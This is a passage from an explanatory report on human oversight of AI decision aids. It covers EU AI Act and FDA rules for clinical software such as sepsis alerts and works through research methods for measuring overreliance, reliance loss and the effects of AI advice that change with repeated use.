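None of these requirements applies yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. The rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the final text sets fixed dates, although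 the Commission had wanted to link the start to the readiness of supporting measures.

The sepsis alert would probably fall under the 2028 date. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, most medical AI counts as high-risk because an outside body has to assess it under existing device law. The medical technology industry lobbied unsuccessfully for medical AI to be regulated only under device law. But the Commission can limit requirements that duplicate device law, and in December 2025 it proposed that the AI Act apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. The oversight rules for hospitals' AI could therefore change again before they take effect.

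It is doubtful that awareness of automation bias will do much good. A reminder did little for the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also argue, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the company that sells a sepsis alert can explain automation bias in its manual, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse looks after. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a requirement about awareness is difficult to enforce, since awareness is much harder to inspect than a stop button.

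In the United States, the question is often whether software counts as a medical device at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained its approach in final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version of 29 January, lists the four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the definition of a device:

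- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, without replacing their judgement.
- It is meant to let them review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

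A sepsis alert that analyses continuous readings from a bedside monitor would fail the condition about signals and count as a device. An alert that uses only occasional measurements might still count as one because of its urgency. In one example from the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from measurements such as weight and blood pressure. It would enforce them if the software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. A warning that a patient may develop sepsis within hours seems closer to the 24-hour prediction.

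Lawyers differ slightly on how the FDA's guidance treats urgency. The law firm AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says that software for time-critical decisions remains a device, and that the FDA warns of automation bias when time is short. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the FDA has removed most of the wording that automatically excluded such software from the exemption. The agency will instead consider time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether a professional can review a recommendation independently.

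In Europe, human oversight is a duty that comes with regulation, while in the United States, giving a professional the chance to review the advice can help exempt software from regulation. The American condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can meet it by displaying its reasons clearly, even if the doctors who use it seldom have time to read them.

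## What human factors research has not settled, and the studies that could settle it

European rules on human oversight and American guidance on reviewing a recommendation both depend on someone being able to tell whether a decision to follow the AI is good. Researchers often can't tell this from their experiments, because they never worked out what a sensible person would have done with the information available.

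### What a well-informed user would have done

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers should compare people's choices with the best choice given what they knew, rather than with how things turned out. In an example similar to one in the paper, someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has chosen sensibly, even if the day stays dry. The usual definition of overreliance, however, depends on the outcome.

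To find the best choice, participants need to know their options, how the researchers will score their choices, and how the AI's advice relates to the truth. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people use an AI's predictions of delays to decide whether to book flights. The AI is right 80% of the time, and participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. The researchers don't tell them how often flights run late.

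Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time ones. If half of all flights run late, a warning means an 80% chance of delay, and participants should turn the flight down. If only a tenth run late, the same warning means a 31% chance, and they should book anyway. Participants can't know how many flights run late, so the researchers can't fairly call either choice a mistake.

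Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their standard applied to 39, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 had at least one condition that gave participants enough information to find the best choice. In 25, the researchers judged participants' answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay. In some, the researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

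If people randomly assigned to receive AI advice in these experiments get more answers right than people without it, researchers can still conclude that the advice caused the difference, but not that either group used its information badly.

Real users rarely know an AI's error rate, so giving participants full information may make an experiment less realistic. Hullman and colleagues argue that withholding information can't recreate the goals and knowledge people have at work. A study could address both points by giving one group full information and another only what a real user would have. Errors that occur only in the second group would come from not knowing enough about the AI, while errors that occur in both would come from using the information badly.

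*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of a best choice into a score. In the earlier example, the person and the AI disagree on 25 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Resolving every disagreement correctly would give 95 correct answers, but there may be nothing in the questions that shows who is right. Suppose the questions are about photographs, and the only useful clue is whether a photograph is sharp or blurred.

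| Photographs | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Blurred | 10 | 3 | 7 |

An ideal user who knows these odds follows the AI on sharp photographs and keeps their own answer on blurred ones. They score 70 + 12 + 7 = 89, which Guo and colleagues call the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is 85, the score from always following the AI, since the AI is better than the person overall. This person could therefore add at most 4 points to the AI's score. Even the ideal user accepts three wrong answers from the AI, which would count as overreliance under the usual definition.

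Now take a real user who follows the AI in 20 of the 25 disagreements but can't tell which ones to choose. They score 84 on average, 5 points below the benchmark. An ideal user who had to follow the AI 20 times would do so on all 15 sharp photographs and 5 blurred ones, and would score 87. So 2 of the 5 lost points come from following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 3 come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. (They express both as shares of the 4 points available.)

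Telling this user to trust the AI less would not recover the 2 points. If they followed it in 15 disagreements, the ideal number, but still chose those 15 blindly, their score would fall to 83. They first need to learn that blurred photographs are different.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school admission questions, most of the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that overreliance cancelled out the benefit of explanations. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would, but this caused little of the loss. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal user barely beat it, so the experiment was a poor test of synergy. In the third experiment, in which participants predicted whether defendants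 would be re-arrested, answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different, because the calculation can treat outcomes known only in hindsight as if they could have been predicted. In the example, this error would raise the benchmark from 89 to 95. Guo and colleagues therefore checked their results with a more cautious calculation that groups similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

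The benchmark also does not account for the cost of checking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that advice can make a rational person's decisions less accurate, because it changes how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a wrong decision costs $100, and a check that always reveals the right answer costs $10. Someone with no idea which of two options is right should check, and will always decide correctly. If an AI is right 92% of the time, following it unchecked costs $8 on average, so they should skip the check, and their accuracy falls to 92%. If the AI is right only 85% of the time, following it unchecked costs $15 on average, so they should still check.

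### Effects that change with use

How much people check may also change after months with an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 that compared decisions with and without an algorithm's help. In every trial some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined whether its effect changed with use or lingered after people lost access to it. (An AI tool did the searching and screening, and Wang corrected many of the details it extracted.)

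Ignoring earlier use can distort even the basic comparison between working with and without AI. Suppose doctors make the right diagnosis at these rates:

| Earlier use of the AI | With AI today | Without AI today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 80% |
| Regular | 84% | 74% |

Suppose a hospital that introduces the AI permanently goes from 80% to 84%, a gain of 4 points. A crossover trial, in which every doctor works both with and without the AI, could overstate that gain. Half the doctors start alone and then get used to the AI, going from 80% to 84%. The other half start with the AI and then lose it, going from 84% to 74%. Averaging the differences of 4 and 10 points gives an apparent benefit of 7 points. The second group's unaided results are too low because these doctors no longer work as they would have if they had never seen the AI.

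If using the AI had instead taught the doctors something, and they scored 83% once they no longer had it, the apparent benefit would be only 2.5 points. The trial would then understate the usefulness of an AI that improves doctors' own skills. At least 65 of the 274 trials used a crossover design.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects, which can be calculated from the table. The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets the AI (86 − 80 = 6 points). The habituation effect is the further change after regular use (84 − 86 = −2). Together they make up the global effect, the hospital's gain of 4 points. The skilling effect is the difference between unaided decisions after regular use and those of people who never had the AI (74 − 80 = −6). Like the Polish colonoscopy results, it could reflect a loss of skill or a change of habit.

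To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it on different dates. Comparing people who have just started with those who have never used it gives the immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new ones gives the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just stopped with those who never started gives the skilling effect. Because each comparison uses results from the same date, a change in the patients or the workload should affect both groups alike.

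The double wedge needs many decision-makers to improve on a simpler method used in many trials, which randomly decides for each case whether to show the advice. In simulations where people gradually came to agree with the AI more, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately only with at least 175 decision-makers when this tendency was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers.

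But the simpler method has a bias that adding participants won't remove. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and regular use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. They have a 90% chance of being right when they agree and a 10% chance when they disagree, so the habit of agreeing raises their accuracy by 16 points (20% × 80%). People who see the AI's advice in only half their cases acquire about half the habit, so the trial underestimates the gain by about 8 points.

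A smaller study could use three groups: one that never has the AI, one that keeps it throughout, and one that loses it after several months. That would measure the global and skilling effects, though not how the benefit develops. Colleagues also influence one another, so researchers may have to assign whole hospitals rather than individual doctors, which again raises the number of doctors needed.

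If a study finds that the benefit of AI advice fades, people may have started to follow the AI blindly or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Records of how often people agree with the AI would also help, since agreement should rise if they are following it blindly and fall if they are ignoring it.

### Which measure captures reliance

Agreement is only one of several measures of reliance, and these measures can give quite different impressions of the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found little consensus on how to do it. Suppose two people answer the same 100 questions, and each disagrees with the AI on 25 of them and switches to its answer on 15 of those.

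| Measure | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 90% | 90% |
| Disagreements in which they switch | 60% | 60% |
| Switches when only the AI is right | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Switches when only the person is right | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Final score | 89 | 83 |

A and B have the same rates of agreement and switching, although A uses the AI much better. B switches 60% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats taking advice as a problem of signal detection, like deciding whether a faint sound was real. This separates how ready someone is to take advice from how well they tell right advice from wrong. A and B are about equally ready to take advice, but only A can tell whether it is right.

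Trust ratings are further removed from the decision. As Musso and Kappes's investment experiments suggest, they may help predict who will consult an AI, but they are a poor substitute for observing how people use its advice.

Even "overreliance" can be calculated in three ways that give different results. The AI is wrong on 15 of the questions, and A ends up with its wrong answer on 8 of them, or 53%. But A had already chosen the same wrong answer alone on 5 of those 8. Counting only the 10 questions that A first got right gives 3 errors, or 30%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides those 3 errors by all 25 disagreements, which gives 12%. Ten of the studies they reviewed took the first approach and looked only at final decisions, while another ten looked at how people changed or kept their first answers.

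Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the counts behind their percentages. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Readers could then use the eight counts to calculate whichever measure they prefer.

For numerical estimates, the weight of advice has its own problems. Campagner et al. (2026) give a version that ignores the direction in which people move. It gives a weight of 0.33 to the baker who saw a forecast of 200 loaves and went from 260 to 280, as if they had moved a third of the way towards the forecast instead of away from it. Raees and Papangelis print the formula with the numerator and denominator swapped, which would give 2.5 for someone who moved 40% of the way. Even the correct formula doesn't show whether moving made the estimate more accurate, so studies should also report how far the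 first and final estimates were from the truth.

Most of these measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies had them do so. But answering first can change how people use the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delaying advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but also made people disregard correct advice more often. A study that asks for first answers may therefore underestimate how much people rely on software that shows its advice immediately.

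A better experiment would randomly divide people into three groups: one with no AI, one that sees the advice immediately, and one that answers before seeing it. Comparing the final answers of the last two groups would show how much asking for a first answer changed behaviour. The group without AI would show how people who saw the advice immediately would probably have answered alone, but only on average, so researchers still couldn't tell which individuals had changed their minds.

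### Influence without ground truth

Comparing groups also works when a question has no correct answer. Wang and Baiocchi describe how researchers can record software's recommendation in every case but show it in only some cases, chosen at random. If decisions match the recommendation more often when people can see it, the software has influenced them.

In Dane County, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by about 5 percentage points. Researchers can calculate this effect without knowing which decisions were right.

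The 5 points are a net figure. Perhaps the judge yielded to the recommendation in 5% of cases, or perhaps the judge yielded in 15% and was provoked into doing the opposite in 10%. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that nobody does the opposite. If that holds, researchers can also estimate what happened in the cases where advice changed the decision:

effect where people yielded = average effect over all cases ÷ share of cases where they yielded

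For example, if showing the recommendation reduced missed court dates by 1 percentage point overall and the judge yielded in 5% of cases, missed court dates must have fallen by 20 points in those cases. Dividing by 5% also multiplies any error in the 1-point estimate by 20, so the trial needs to be large.

Researchers can't run a chatbot silently in quite this way, because its replies depend on what the user types. They can instead assign its opinions at random, as in the trial with the farming cooperative. This design measures the chatbot's influence but not whether it does harm. If both options are defensible, Hullman and colleagues' standard gives no reason to call either choice a mistake. The design also doesn't show why people follow the chatbot.

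An experiment could test whether an AI agent's opinion sways people mainly because they lack the opposing arguments or because they defer to the agent. Before deciding, some participants would get the agent's randomly chosen opinion and the strongest case for each option. Others would get only the agent's opinion and its arguments. If the opinion mattered much less in the first group, people had been swayed mainly because they lacked the opposing arguments. If it mattered just as much, they were probably deferring to the agent, and better arguments wouldn't protect their independence.

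The researchers should also record which alternatives people examined and what they looked up, as *Does AI Help or Harm?* recommends for studies of advice in general. Two analysts may choose the same measure of productivity, one after comparing several and the other because the agent had already written the code for it. Experts who don't know the agent's opinion could then judge whether each analysis was sound, without agreeing on a single correct answer.

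### From short tasks to professional work

Most experiments are much simpler than an analyst's work with an agent. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments from a survey of the field by Vivian Lai and colleagues, and all 46 involve classifying cases or predicting a number. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 articles published between 2013 and June 2023. The researchers found 131 sequences of interaction between people and AI, some of which fit more than one pattern.

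| What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer appears together with the problem | 67 |
| The person answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 28 |
| The person has to request help | 25 |
| The AI gives related information instead of an answer | 16 |
| The person can adjust or correct the AI | 9 |
| The person or the AI can hand over the decision | 9 |
| The AI leads a dialogue | 6 |

The search ended about seven months after ChatGPT appeared, so conversation is now more common in experiments than these figures suggest. The participants have changed less. In the older articles, 60 of 108 decision tasks used non-experts. In 20 of the 22 more recent studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About a third of those 22 studies used a simulated AI. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees,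 Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on human–AI interaction largely overlooks realistic decisions. Medicine has more trials with professionals, but Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, most of them medical, and found that about three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

It is hard to predict how these differences affect the results. A doctor has more reason than a crowd worker to check an AI's advice, because a patient could die, but may also have another 20 patients waiting. Wrong advice misled experienced radiologists as well as students in a flight simulator, so that finding seems to apply widely. But the rate at which wrong advice misleads people in one setting is much less likely to hold in another, because it depends on the stakes, the workload and how often the AI is wrong.

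Chatbots and agents raise problems that a single recommendation doesn't. A person may use the same system to correct an essay and then plan a holiday. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026) notes that researchers know relatively little about how people revise their beliefs about a system's accuracy between such tasks. An agent may also make dozens of small choices before a person sees anything to accept or reject. Wang and Baiocchi's methods assume a fixed algorithm that gives one recommendation. Both researchers acknowledge that language models break this assumption, partly because the models can adapt to the user over time.

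To find out whether laboratory results hold at work, researchers could study the same professionals in both settings. Insurance staff, for example, could first assess test claims with known answers while an AI advises them, which would show how often each person follows right and wrong advice. Researchers would then track the staff's ordinary work with an AI for six months to see whether people who resist wrong advice in the test also catch more of the AI's errors at work. About 200 people would usually be enough to detect even a weak correlation of 0.2. But the test would have to be longer than most, because someone who follows half of all wrong advice in the long run could easily follow 3 or 7 out of 10 wrong suggestions in a short test, and this noise would hide a real relationship.

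To study agents, the researchers would first have to decide which choices matter, such as how to measure productivity in the farming analysis. They could then record whether the person or the agent made each choice, and whether the person saw any alternatives. When a new version of the AI arrived, half the teams could receive it immediately and the other half a few months later. Comparing the two groups would show whether people carry old habits over to a system that makes different mistakes. The findings would also depend less on the first model, which may be obsolete by the end of a long trial.

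Counting errors at work is difficult if the AI seldom makes them, and researchers can't deliberately give wrong advice about real patients. But they could add old scans with known diagnoses to a radiologist's ordinary list, attach wrong advice to some, and remove all the old scans before anyone acted on the results. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. The radiologists would have to agree to this in advance, and knowing about the test scans might make them more careful. But they would read the test scans at their usual pace, among real patients' scans, without knowing which were tests.
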